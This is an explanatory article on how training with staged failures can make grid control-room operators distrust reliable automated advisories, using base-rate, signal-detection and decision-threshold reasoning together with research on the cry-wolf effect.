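# When training makes operators distrust reliable automated advisories

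## What does it mean to trust an advisory too little?

An advisory is a warning, a diagnosis or a recommended action that software gives to a human operator, who decides whether to act on it. Cockpits, hospital wards, chemical plants and electric grid control rooms all use such software, and all of it is sometimes wrong, so organisations train operators to catch its mistakes. Sometimes the training goes too far, and an operator ends up trusting the software less than its record on the job warrants, a result we can call overshoot. It is easy to miss because an operator who rejects a sound warning looks careful at the time.

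### The control room

An electric grid has to match generation to demand from second to second, and no line can carry more than its limit for long. Operators work in control rooms day and night, watching power flows, voltages and the state of switches across a whole region. They can open and close switches remotely and order power stations to raise or lower output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the reliability rules in North America. Its *PER-005-2 — Operations Personnel Training* (2014) reserves the title of system operator for staff of balancing authorities (which keep supply and demand even within an area), transmission operators (which run the high-voltage lines) and reliability coordinators (which watch over a wider region). These operators hold a NERC certificate and make the decision, whatever the software recommends.

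Operators receive messages all the time. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, notes that even ordinary weather can cause many alarms. The simplest messages indicate only that a measured value has crossed a limit. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, call such yes-or-no alerts the most widely used decision aid. Newer tools also recommend actions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations in real time.

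Operators practise on a simulator, which is a copy of the control-room software connected to a computer model of the grid. An instructor trips lines, simulates storms and plays the part of power stations and neighbouring control rooms on the telephone. This training is compulsory for some operators. Bose, Podmore and Spanel quote the NERC requirement for emergency training on simulation technology, which covers organisations responsible for certain critical operating limits. If the simulated control room includes an advisory tool, the instructor also decides when the tool will be right and when it will be wrong, which nobody can do with the real tool.

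### An invented example: the overload tool

A power line that carries too much current heats up and sags. If nobody reduces the current, protective equipment may switch the line off, which moves its load onto neighbouring lines and may overload them too. A hypothetical but realistic tool guards against this by using live flows and forecasts of demand and wind to predict overloads. When it calculates that a line will exceed its limit within the next half hour, it shows the operator a message that identifies the line, estimates the size of the overload, and recommends shifting generation from one power station to another.

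The tool can warn of an overload that was never going to happen, which is a false alarm, or fail to warn of a real one, which is a miss. It can also correctly predict an overload but suggest the wrong remedy, so an operator may sensibly accept the warning and pick a different power station. Engineers describe the tool's warnings by the hit rate, which is the share of real events that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of normal situations that trigger one. An operator can't tell from either rate alone how likely a particular warning is to be true, because that also depends on how rare overloads are.

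### Disuse and misuse

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley named two errors in using automation, and researchers still use their terms. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. Misuse is relying on it so heavily that the operator stops monitoring it or lets its answer replace their own judgement. *Trust in Automation* (2004), a research review by Lee and See, cites an example of each. In the misuse case, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In the disuse case, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

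Judging whether operators underuse an advisory requires a standard for how much use is enough. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, bases its standard on a rational decision maker, who uses an aid whenever doing so increases gains or reduces losses. Disuse is failing to use the aid in those cases, and misuse is using it when one would do better without it. An operator who ignores a bad tool is therefore doing the job properly. Whether operators underuse the overload tool depends on how good its warnings are and on the consequences of wrongly following or ignoring them.

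Measuring disuse is harder than defining it. In one of the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 pictures of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. Before answering, they saw the verdict of a "contrast detector" that was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The researchers counted errors made when the detector was wrong as misuse, and errors made when it was right as disuse. The estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, so misuse looked like the bigger problem. But the measure is crude, because some of the errors counted as disuse must come from students who looked hard, saw no soldier and had reasonable grounds for trusting their own eyes. By the researchers' own definition, a reasonable decision that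 turns out badly is not disuse.

The result reversed when the students saw the detector's answer only after giving their own. At the end they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them cafeteria coupons, at 50 cents for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81 per cent chose their own. This is nearly pure disuse, since the students had the numbers in front of them and nothing to check. The comparison with the earlier result is limited, because this was a single choice about payment rather than 200 judgements about pictures. The stakes were also low. Still, these students had no professional pride invested in spotting soldiers, whereas an operator with twenty years at the console has more reason to back his or her own judgement, and will sometimes be right to do so.

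Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012), found a similar shortfall without any such choice. Sixty students searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red or green cue to help them. The researchers measured accuracy with d', a standard measure of how well someone tells targets from non-targets, on which zero is guessing. Students in the groups with the better cues scored 2.05 in their first round with cues and 2.39 in their second. They would have scored 3.03 if they had followed the cue every time. They did worse than that because they gave the cue too little weight, even though looking at the grid should have given them extra information.

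### Acting on alarms, and resting on silence

Operators get information from a warning tool's silence as well as from its alarms, and they can distrust one without distrusting the other. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested this distinction after an experiment with a simulated production task, and Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, based an analysis of warning systems on it. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alarm, as when an operator shifts generation because the overload tool has issued a warning. Reliance is taking no action when the system is silent, as when an operator leaves a heavily loaded line alone because no warning has appeared.

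In principle, compliance and reliance should respond to different evidence. False alarms are a reason to comply less with a tool's warnings, while misses are a reason to rely less on its silence. A trainer who stages ten false overload warnings therefore gives trainees a reason to reduce only their compliance. But people don't always keep the two separate. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, when the red cues were poor, the green ones also lost influence.

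Research on AI systems often uses "reliance" for taking a system's advice in general. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), for instance, uses "overreliance" for roughly what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse, including the acceptance of wrong answers. "Following advice" is a safer phrase for that broad sense, and it leaves "reliance" for Meyer's narrower one.

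### Trust is not the same as what the operator does

Trust is an attitude, whereas disuse, misuse, compliance and reliance are behaviours. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach his or her goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

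Circumstances often keep operators from using a tool they trust. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a tool and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether operators use a tool. An operator who ignores an overload warning may distrust the tool, or may be on the phone about a substation fire. Operators may also follow advice they think is wrong because a procedure requires it. A log of accepted and rejected advisories therefore cannot show by itself whether operators trust the tool, and a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching them work.

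Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the automation's capabilities and tends to produce misuse, while distrust falls short of them and tends to produce disuse. They also call for specificity, which matters a good deal for training: trust should attach to particular functions and conditions rather than to the tool as a whole. Suppose the overload tool is dependable on ordinary days but poor when a line is out for maintenance and nobody has entered the outage into its model. One trainee may usefully learn exactly that, while another concludes from the same failures that the tool is unreliable, which is false on most days of the year. Both would probably do well in an exercise about missing outages.

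### Checking is not disuse

Cross-checking means looking at independent data before accepting or rejecting an advisory. For an overload warning, that might mean checking the live measurements on the line, running a separate power-flow study or calling the neighbouring control room. An operator who checks every warning this way and then follows the sound ones is slow, but is not disusing the tool, because they still act on good advice.

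If checking a warning takes longer than the time left before the overload, the line is harmed just as it would have been if the operator had dismissed the warning. But a slow checker needs a faster display or a rule about which warnings can go unchecked, whereas an operator who rejects sound warnings needs to change their mind about the tool. The check also needs to be independent of the warning. Comparing the warning with a second screen that uses the same faulty measurement is not much of a check, even if it feels like one.

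### Why trainers stage failures, and how that goes wrong

There are serious reasons to stage failures in training. The Royal Majesty grounding shows how much harm misuse can do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies and found complacency, meaning slack monitoring of automation under a heavy load of other tasks, in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the errors people make when they let an imperfect aid guide them. Trainers therefore have good reason to doubt that a lecture will be enough. And if a good tool seldom fails, an operator could work for months without seeing a failure, so the simulator is the obvious place to see one.

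Training can overshoot in three ways. The first is a course full of tool failures. Simulator time is scarce and the instructor wants every trainee to catch the tool making a mistake, so in scenario after scenario the right answer is to reject its advice. Trainees quickly learn what an exercise rewards, and they may leave with a habit of rejecting advice and very little practice at acting promptly on a correct warning.

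Training can also mislead operators when the tool's failure rate in the session differs from its rate in the field, even if the scenarios are varied and nobody is trying to trick anyone. Trainees judge how often the tool errs from what they see in the session, where the instructor chooses the mix of events. The staged failures may also reflect an older version of the tool, or conditions that rarely arise in the region the trainees will run.

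The last is a single vivid false alarm. A trainee might follow a false overload warning, cut output at the wrong power station, black out a simulated city and then have to explain it to colleagues at the debriefing. One event is weak statistical evidence about the tool, but it may well be what the trainee remembers. This differs from the cry-wolf effect as researchers usually study it, in which people respond more slowly to true alarms, or stop responding, after experiencing false ones, typically many of them. Lee and See note that trust depends on a history that can include indirect experience, such as gossip, so the story of the blackout can also damage the trust of operators who were not in the room.

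Some operators will have been wary of automated advisories before the course began. Power systems have been slow to adopt machine-learning tools, and *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022) attributes this partly to the work culture of control rooms. If a trainee rejects sound advice at the end of a course, nobody can tell whether the training is at fault unless someone assessed the trainee's trust at the start.

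## When is ignoring an advisory a mistake?

Ignoring a warning is a mistake if acting on it, or checking it first, would have been better on average. That depends on how likely the warning was to be true when it arrived, and on what the operator stood to gain or lose.

### How likely is a warning to be true?

Suppose the overload tool monitors one busy line, and each half-hour counts as a separate case. An overload is coming in 2 per cent of half-hours, which is the base rate. The tool has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which most people would consider good.

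In 10,000 half-hours, or about seven months, the line heads for an overload 200 times. The tool warns of 190 of these and misses 10. In the other 9,800 half-hours it issues 98 false warnings. The operator therefore sees 288 warnings, of which 190, or 66 per cent, are true. Although the tool is good, about a third of its warnings are false.

The share of alarms that are true is the predictive value. If b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

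predictive value = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

which here is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0098), or 0.66. The false warnings pile up because normal half-hours outnumber overloads by 49 to 1, and 1 per cent of a large number is still a fair number. Odds make the same point. Before the warning, the odds of an overload are 1 to 49. The warning multiplies them by H/F, which is 95, and that gives 95 to 49, or roughly two to one. The factor of 95 is a property of the tool, but the 1 to 49 is a property of the grid, and no amount of testing the tool will reveal it.

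Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, analysed devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Even if such a device detects nearly every danger and rarely mistakes safe conditions for danger, only a small proportion of its alarms will be true, because cars are so rarely about to crash. An extreme case is a detector of plastic explosives in luggage, once considered by the US Federal Aviation Administration, with a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, cite an estimate that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every true one, which implies about one bomb in 95 million bags.

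An aid's overall accuracy cannot replace this calculation. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated an aid for subway baggage screeners that was right 90 per cent of the time. Because 30 per cent of the bags contained a forbidden item, the aid would be expected to give 27 true alarms and 7 false ones per 100 bags, so about four in five alarms would be true. If only 2 per cent of the bags contained one, about 16 per cent of the same aid's alarms would be true.

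As overloads become rarer, the overload tool's alerts become less reliable and its silence becomes more reliable. When the tool is silent, an overload is coming in only about one half-hour in a thousand. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on simulated quality control that varied only how often faults occurred. As faults became more common, the predictive value of an alarm rose from 0.1 to 0.9, while the chance that silence meant "no fault" fell from 0.98 to 0.41. An instructor who stages an overload every ten minutes raises the base rate in the same way.

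### Why designers choose tools that over-warn

A designer could reduce false warnings by setting the tool to warn only on stronger evidence, but it would then miss more overloads. Signal detection theory separates two properties of any detector. Sensitivity is how well the detector distinguishes two states, such as overload and no overload. The response criterion, or threshold, is how much evidence is needed to trigger an alarm.

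Swets and colleagues illustrate the difference with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so any threshold between 10 and 40 will misclassify some eyes. Lowering the threshold finds more disease but alarms more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse. Only a measurement with less overlap between the two groups can reduce both missed disease and false alarms.

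The accuracy measure d', from the digit-search experiment, expresses sensitivity as the distance between the two groups in standard deviations. For the overload tool it is about 4, if the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Holding it there and moving only the threshold gives these results over the same seven months:

| Threshold | Overloads caught (of 200) | Overloads missed | False warnings | Predictive value |
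|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 162 | 38 | 10 | 94% |
| As in the example | 190 | 10 | 98 | 66% |
| Lenient | 198 | 2 | 490 | 29% |

An operator who knew only the predictive values would probably call the strict version the best tool, although it misses 19 times as many overloads as the lenient one.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Swets and colleagues give a formula for it that dates from 1954. The detector should raise an alarm when the evidence is at least S times as likely in a real event as in a normal situation, where S is the odds against the event multiplied by the ratio of two stakes. The first stake is the benefit of correct silence plus the harm of a false alarm, and the second is the benefit of a correct alarm plus the harm of a miss. If a real overload matters ten times as much as a false warning, S is 49 × 1/10, or 4.9, and the best threshold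 is very close to the one in the example. If it matters a hundred times as much, S falls to 0.49. The tool should then warn on much weaker evidence, and its predictive value drops to about 36 per cent. Nearly two in three warnings would be false even though the designer had set the threshold correctly.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, note that designers tend to set alarm thresholds very low, which engineers call the fail-safe approach, and that in safety-related work a miss usually has worse consequences than a false alarm. But some designers set low thresholds for poor reasons. According to Swets and colleagues, buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers were willing to comply. Parasuraman and Riley blamed much disuse on false alarms, which they traced to designers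 who set the trade-off between misses and false alarms without considering the base rate. However, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

### Follow, check or ignore

When a warning appears, the operator can follow it, cross-check it or ignore it. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient may have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advised them to withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treat without further testing when it is above a higher one, and test only in between.

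The thresholds for an operator follow from three quantities. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true warning, compared with ignoring it. Let C be the cost of acting on a false one, such as running an expensive power station for an hour without need. Let k be the cost of a check, and assume for now that the check always gives the right answer. If the warning is true with probability p, the average results are:

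- ignoring: 0
- following: pB − (1 − p)C
- checking: pB − k

A checker incurs k on every warning but acts only on true ones, so the term with C disappears. Checking beats ignoring when p is above k/B. Following beats checking when (1 − p)C, the average loss from acting on false warnings, is less than k, which means that p is above 1 − k/C. If the operator cannot check, following beats ignoring when p is above C/(B + C).

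With the invented values B = 100, C = 10 and k = 2, ignoring is best only when p is below 2 per cent, checking is best from 2 to 80 per cent, and following is best above 80 per cent. If no check is possible, the operator should follow any warning that has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being true. With the same B and C, checking would never be the best choice if k were more than about 9.

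At the overload tool's 66 per cent, checking a warning earns about 64 units on average, following it without checking earns about 63, and ignoring it earns nothing. An operator who follows every warning without checking is therefore making only a very small mistake.

B is the average difference that the operator's action makes. It is smaller than the cost of a blackout because most ignored overloads don't cause one. Protective equipment may act in time, or a neighbouring control room may notice.

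The right choice also changes with conditions on the grid. The table keeps the tool's hit rate and false-alarm rate fixed, which a real tool would not quite manage, and varies only how often overloads occur:

| Overloads occur in | Predictive value | Best choice if a check is possible | Best choice if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 half-hour in 10 | 91% | Follow | Follow |
| 1 in 50 | 66% | Check | Follow |
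| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | Check | Ignore, narrowly |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.9% | Ignore, narrowly | Ignore |

The top row might describe a heatwave with a major line out of service, and the bottom row a mild Sunday in spring. Ignoring the same message from the same tool could be a serious error during the heatwave but good practice on the Sunday.

Real checks are sometimes wrong, which can make checking worse than simply following the warning. Suppose that the operator's own study of power flows confirms only 90 per cent of true warnings, and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of false ones. The lower threshold rises only slightly, from 2 per cent to just under 3. But the upper one falls from 80 per cent to about 38, because the operator now dismisses one true warning in ten after checking. If 66 per cent of warnings are true, it is best to follow them without checking, and an operator who checks every time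 loses about 5 units per warning. A warning can also be confirmed and still probably be false. Swets and colleagues cite a 1991 calculation for company employees, of whom about 0.3 per cent carried HIV. Even after positive results on both a screening test and a confirmatory test, the probability of infection was only 13 per cent.

### When distrust does harm

An operator can therefore trust a tool far too little without getting worse results. For example, a trainee might leave a course believing that 30 per cent of the overload tool's warnings are true, when the real figure is 66 per cent. Because 30 per cent still lies between the thresholds of 2 and 80 per cent, the trainee checks every warning, as a perfectly informed colleague would. If we again assume that the check is always right, their results are identical.

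Another trainee took a worse course and believes that only 1 per cent of the warnings are true. That is below the lower threshold, so the trainee ignores them all, which results in a loss of about 64 units per warning, or about 18,400 over the seven months.

Medical writers also note that a test result has no practical effect if it changes a doctor's belief but not the decision. A National Academies Press text describes a patient whose probability of disease would be 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one. Many doctors would skip the test because they would treat the patient either way.

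Whether a belief is harmful can depend on the time available. A trainee who believes that 5 per cent of the warnings are true will check them when there is time, and do as well as anyone. When there is no time to check, trainees will act on a warning only if they believe that more than 9 per cent are true, so this trainee will ignore every warning. An exercise that always allows time to check would not reveal the problem.

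A misjudgment that crosses the upper threshold does much less harm. In a week when 91 per cent of the warnings are true, an operator who thinks the figure is 70 will check warnings they should simply have followed. That wastes about 1 unit per warning, provided the check leaves enough time to act.

This assumes an operator who applies the thresholds consistently. In experiments, many people instead respond to roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true, and for them every loss of trust does some harm. The thresholds still show where distrust does the most harm.

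An operator can also know exactly how reliable the tool is but be wrong about the stakes. Suppose the trainee who blacked out a simulated city remembers the true predictive value, 66 per cent, but now feels that the harm from acting on a false warning is 200 instead of 10. With no time to check, their threshold for acting becomes 200/300, or 67 per cent, so they ignore every warning. More statistics about the tool's accuracy would not help them much, because they already believe the correct figure.

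### Can it be rational to ignore alarms?

Some operators are right to ignore alarms. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba showed that most alarms can be false even when the detector is sensitive, and an operator who stops responding in that situation may have correctly learned that most of them are false. Ignoring every alarm can look like negligence. But Manzey and colleagues point out that an operator who weighs expected values and can't check the alarms should respond to all of them or none, depending on whether their predictive value exceeds the operator's threshold. On that view, responding to some alarms and ignoring other identical ones is harder to justify than ignoring them all.

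The argument for ignoring advisories is much weaker where a missed event does far more harm than a false alarm. If one alarm in N is true and no check is possible, ignoring alarms is rational only when the good done by acting on a true one is less than N − 1 times the harm done by acting on a false one. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials asked whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. At that rate, pilots should respond if acting on a true alarm does at least 19 times as much good as acting on a false one does harm. When the warning is that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, a needless climb surely does little harm compared with a crash. In the overload example, raising B from 100 to 10,000 lowers the threshold for following without a check from 9 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the threshold for checking from 2 per cent to 0.02 per cent.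 An operator who had seen hundreds of false warnings in a row could still be wrong to ignore the next one.

Taken literally, the formula would require operators to respond to nearly everything, because it leaves out the limit on their time. Suppose the lenient version of the tool watches 200 lines like the one in the example. It would issue about 27 warnings an hour, and at five minutes each, checking them all would take more than two hours of work per hour. k must then also account for the warnings the operator doesn't get to, so it is much larger than 2, and the thresholds rise with it.

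Acting on false alarms can also cause more trouble than it first appears. Swets and colleagues note that a single aircraft circling a busy airport after a wind-shear alarm can strain air traffic control for several hours. They also recount that the Federal Aviation Administration once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on commercial airliners because the devices distracted pilots and controllers so badly. Even for aircraft wings, where a missed crack risks lives and a false finding costs money, they argue that a lenient threshold can produce an unworkable number of false findings because cracks are so rare.

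The strongest reason to ignore alarms is that the operator has too many of them, and it holds even when the stakes are high. But that reason doesn't help the operator choose which ones to ignore, and an operator who drops warnings at random to keep up will drop true ones as well. It is better to raise the tool's threshold or rank its warnings, though an operator usually can't do either in the middle of a shift.

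Letting each person choose their own threshold has worked poorly. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 per cent. Differences in skill between the bases explained some of this variation, but Swets and colleagues also concluded that nobody was controlling the technicians' thresholds. A control room that has never estimated B, C and k is in a similar position, and its instructors have no firm basis for marking an ignored warning as an error when the chance that it was true was, say, 5 per cent.

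## Do false alarms make operators ignore true ones?

In laboratory studies, false alarms often make people ignore true ones when most alarms are false and people have no way to check them. People who can check an alarm usually do so instead of ignoring it. Studies of working air traffic controllers have found little sign that false alerts make them miss real conflicts, but those studies are less conclusive than they first appear.

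### The first experiments

In the fable, a boy raises false alarms about a wolf until the villagers stop coming. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named his 1984 book on false alarms, *Cry Wolf*, after the story.

In 1995 Getty and colleagues measured how much false warnings slow people's responses. According to Manzey and colleagues, people responded quickly even when most warnings were false, as long as at least 39 per cent were true. They responded slowly when only 25 per cent were true, the lowest value in the experiment.

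In the same year Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested people with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most participants answered only some of the alarms, and answered a larger share when more were true. Psychologists call this probability matching. Someone who learns that 80 per cent of the alarms are true answers about 80 per cent. Only about a tenth of the participants took the more rational course of answering nearly all or nearly none.

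Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true reduces accuracy more than it seems to. Suppose 75 per cent of the alarms are true and both kinds of error do equal harm. The best policy is then to answer every alarm, which is right 75 per cent of the time. A person who answers a random 75 per cent of them is right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and ignores a quarter of the true alarms. False alarms can therefore cause disuse even when they are a minority.

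### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey and colleagues gave 256 students a wider range of alarms than earlier researchers had used, and varied whether the students could check them. The students ran a simulated control room for a chemical plant. They did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected about six containers of the finished product a minute. A red light meant the product was faulty and a green light meant it was good, and the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

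The alarm system was poor. It caught 80 per cent of the faulty batches but also flagged 40 per cent of the good ones, a d' of about 1.1, compared with about 4 for the invented overload tool. The researchers varied how often faults occurred to create five groups in which 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were true. Students gained two points for each correct decision on a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether they missed a fault or did needless rework.

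The students knew how good their alarms were. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision, and then the researchers showed them the true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. So if they ignored alarms afterwards, it wasn't because they had misjudged the tool.

In experiment 1, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 21 students whose alarms were 70 or 90 per cent true, 16 responded to almost all of them and the other five responded to most. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of them, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all, including one whose alarms were false nine times in ten.

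The points system favoured ignoring the alarms for most of the 16 students who did so. In the group where 30 per cent of the alarms were true, a student who ignored them all would be right 70 per cent of the time. Students in that group who mixed their responses answered 47 per cent of the alarms on average, and would be right only about 51 per cent of the time. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms placed more orders. Manzey and colleagues add that the same behaviour would not be safe in a real plant.

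In Experiment 2, another 80 students could check an alarm by opening a menu, waiting two seconds and viewing an image of the container's heat distribution, which was always accurate. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic. The researchers expected students to check most when half of the alarms were true, and to go on ignoring alarms that were nearly always false. Instead, students whose alarms were 90 per cent false checked almost all of them. In the two groups with the least reliable alarms, nobody ignored more than 90 per cent of their alarms, and only two students ignored more than half in the second round.

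Students with the least reliable alarms made the correct decision on 98 per cent of them, while students whose alarms were 70 per cent true managed only 82 per cent, because they followed many alarms without checking. But the extra checking took time. Students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms placed about 61 orders on average, nearly a fifth fewer than the 75 or so in experiment 1.

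The students also treated two risks differently even though the points were the same. When 90 per cent of the alarms were true, most students accepted a 10 per cent chance of reworking a good container. When 10 per cent were true, they would not accept a 10 per cent chance of letting a bad one through. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made a miss feel worse, or that people generally find it easier to forgive themselves for acting on a false alarm than for ignoring a true one.

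Experiments 3 and 4, with 60 students each, discouraged checking in different ways. In experiment 3 the students had to inspect two measurements instead of one, and a check took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern across the groups hardly changed, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80 per cent of their alarms. In experiment 4 the students had a third task, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. This time the students with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. When 70 per cent of the alarms were true, students mostly followed them without checking.

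| Experiment | Students | Could they check? | Other work | Response when 90% of alarms were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Arithmetic | Answered about 16% by the second round |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Arithmetic | Checked almost all |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Arithmetic | Checked more often than they ignored |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | Arithmetic and valves | Ignored most |

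It is fairly safe to conclude that a heavier workload brings the cry-wolf effect back, since Bliss and Dunn also found in 2000 that it strengthens the effect. The evidence that a slower check does not bring it back is weaker, because it comes from groups of 12 students and a comparison between separate experiments. A check that took several minutes might well have discouraged the students from checking. The students in experiment 4 could check an alarm whenever they liked, and many stopped because they were busy. Similarly, an operator may check every warning in a quiet training session and then ignore the same warnings during a storm.

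All four experiments probably make responding look easier than it is. The students responded with a couple of mouse clicks, whereas an operator who answers an overload warning has to move generation from one power station to another and explain why. When students could check an alarm, the check also gave them the right answer every time.

### People settle into habits

Averages can hide what individuals do. In Schuler and Yang's *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, 41 students steered a simulated drone and looked for people in sets of photographs. An aid sounded an alarm when it detected someone, and 70 per cent of its alarms were true. Students could switch to the photographs at any time, but switching took half a second and hid the steering display. Nobody told them how reliable the aid was, though they saw their results after each of the 100 trials.

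In the first 25 trials the students followed 29 per cent of the alarms without looking at the photographs, and in the last 25 they followed 54 per cent. The group seemed to be moving towards matching the aid's 70 per cent, but the average was a poor guide to individual students. By the end about 15 students followed almost every alarm blindly, about as many almost never did, and only around ten were in between. The measure doesn't distinguish students who checked every alarm from those who ignored every alarm, so the students who almost never followed blindly may have been checking the alarms rather than ignoring them.

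Practice with an aid that made many mistakes had also made these students more willing to follow it. They had seen its successes and failures in their true proportions.

The effect of a false alarm can also depend on when it comes. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 80 drivers each received three alerts that an ambulance or police car was approaching from behind. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next emergency vehicle by an average of 8.45 seconds, compared with 1.58 seconds for those whose first alert was true. The drivers had never used the system before, so they had only the first alert to judge it by. By the third alert, when everyone had experienced one true and one false alert, the two groups' delays were about equal.

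### Do false alarms also spoil the silence?

Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a tool's warnings, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when the tool gives no warning. If the two are separate, staged false warnings should not reduce trainees' reliance. Experimenters disagree about whether they do.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) reports an experiment designed to answer this question. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and in half of them the gauge moved out of its safe range, which counted as a failure. One group had no alarm and one had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and a fourth group's alarm gave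 no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students in the last two groups which kind of error to expect.

As expected, false alarms lowered compliance. When an alarm was true, students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to report the failure, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. They still reported 93 per cent of the true alarms, so the cry-wolf effect mostly slowed their responses and rarely made them ignore an alarm. Misses had no such effect, and students in the miss group answered the alarms they got in 0.37 seconds.

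The disputed result is that students in the false-alarm group steered much worse during quiet periods than students with the perfect alarm. Their system never missed a failure, so they should have been able to ignore the gauge until an alarm sounded, but their poor steering suggests that they were watching it anyway. Steering error before any alarm or failure averaged 243 in the false-alarm group, 182 in the miss group, and between about 100 and 130 in both the perfect-alarm and no-aid groups. The difference between the false-alarm and miss groups could be chance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, while misses lower only reliance.

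Another explanation is that students in the false-alarm group glanced at the gauge early in a trial to prepare for an alarm, since one sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues consider this but object that these students were slower to decide, not faster. They also suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to regard the whole system as error-prone, and that frequent sounds may themselves disrupt steering. If annoyance is the cause, false overload warnings could make an operator distrust the tool's silence as well as its warnings. But if the students were only preparing for an alarm, the result would probably disappear with a tool that seldom gives a warning.

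Wickens and Colcombe report evidence for the other side in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots did a steering task while a cockpit display warned of nearby aircraft. When the researchers switched from a system with equal numbers of false alarms and misses to one with four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better. The better steering fits the idea that pilots rely more on a system that misses less. But it doesn't test whether false alarms harm reliance, because the second system also had fewer misses, which could have outweighed any harm from the false alarms. Dixon and colleagues tested this more cleanly by keeping misses at zero in their false-alarm group.

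Manzey and colleagues also found no spillover. In their second experiment, students relied on the green light most in the group where 98 per cent of green lights were right, although nine in ten of that group's alarms were false. When the share of correct green lights fell from 98 to 93 per cent, students went from checking almost none of them to checking about 40 per cent. The researchers caution that the experiments were not designed to detect spillover. However, in a digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, poor red cues weakened the influence of green ones, which supports Dixon and colleagues.

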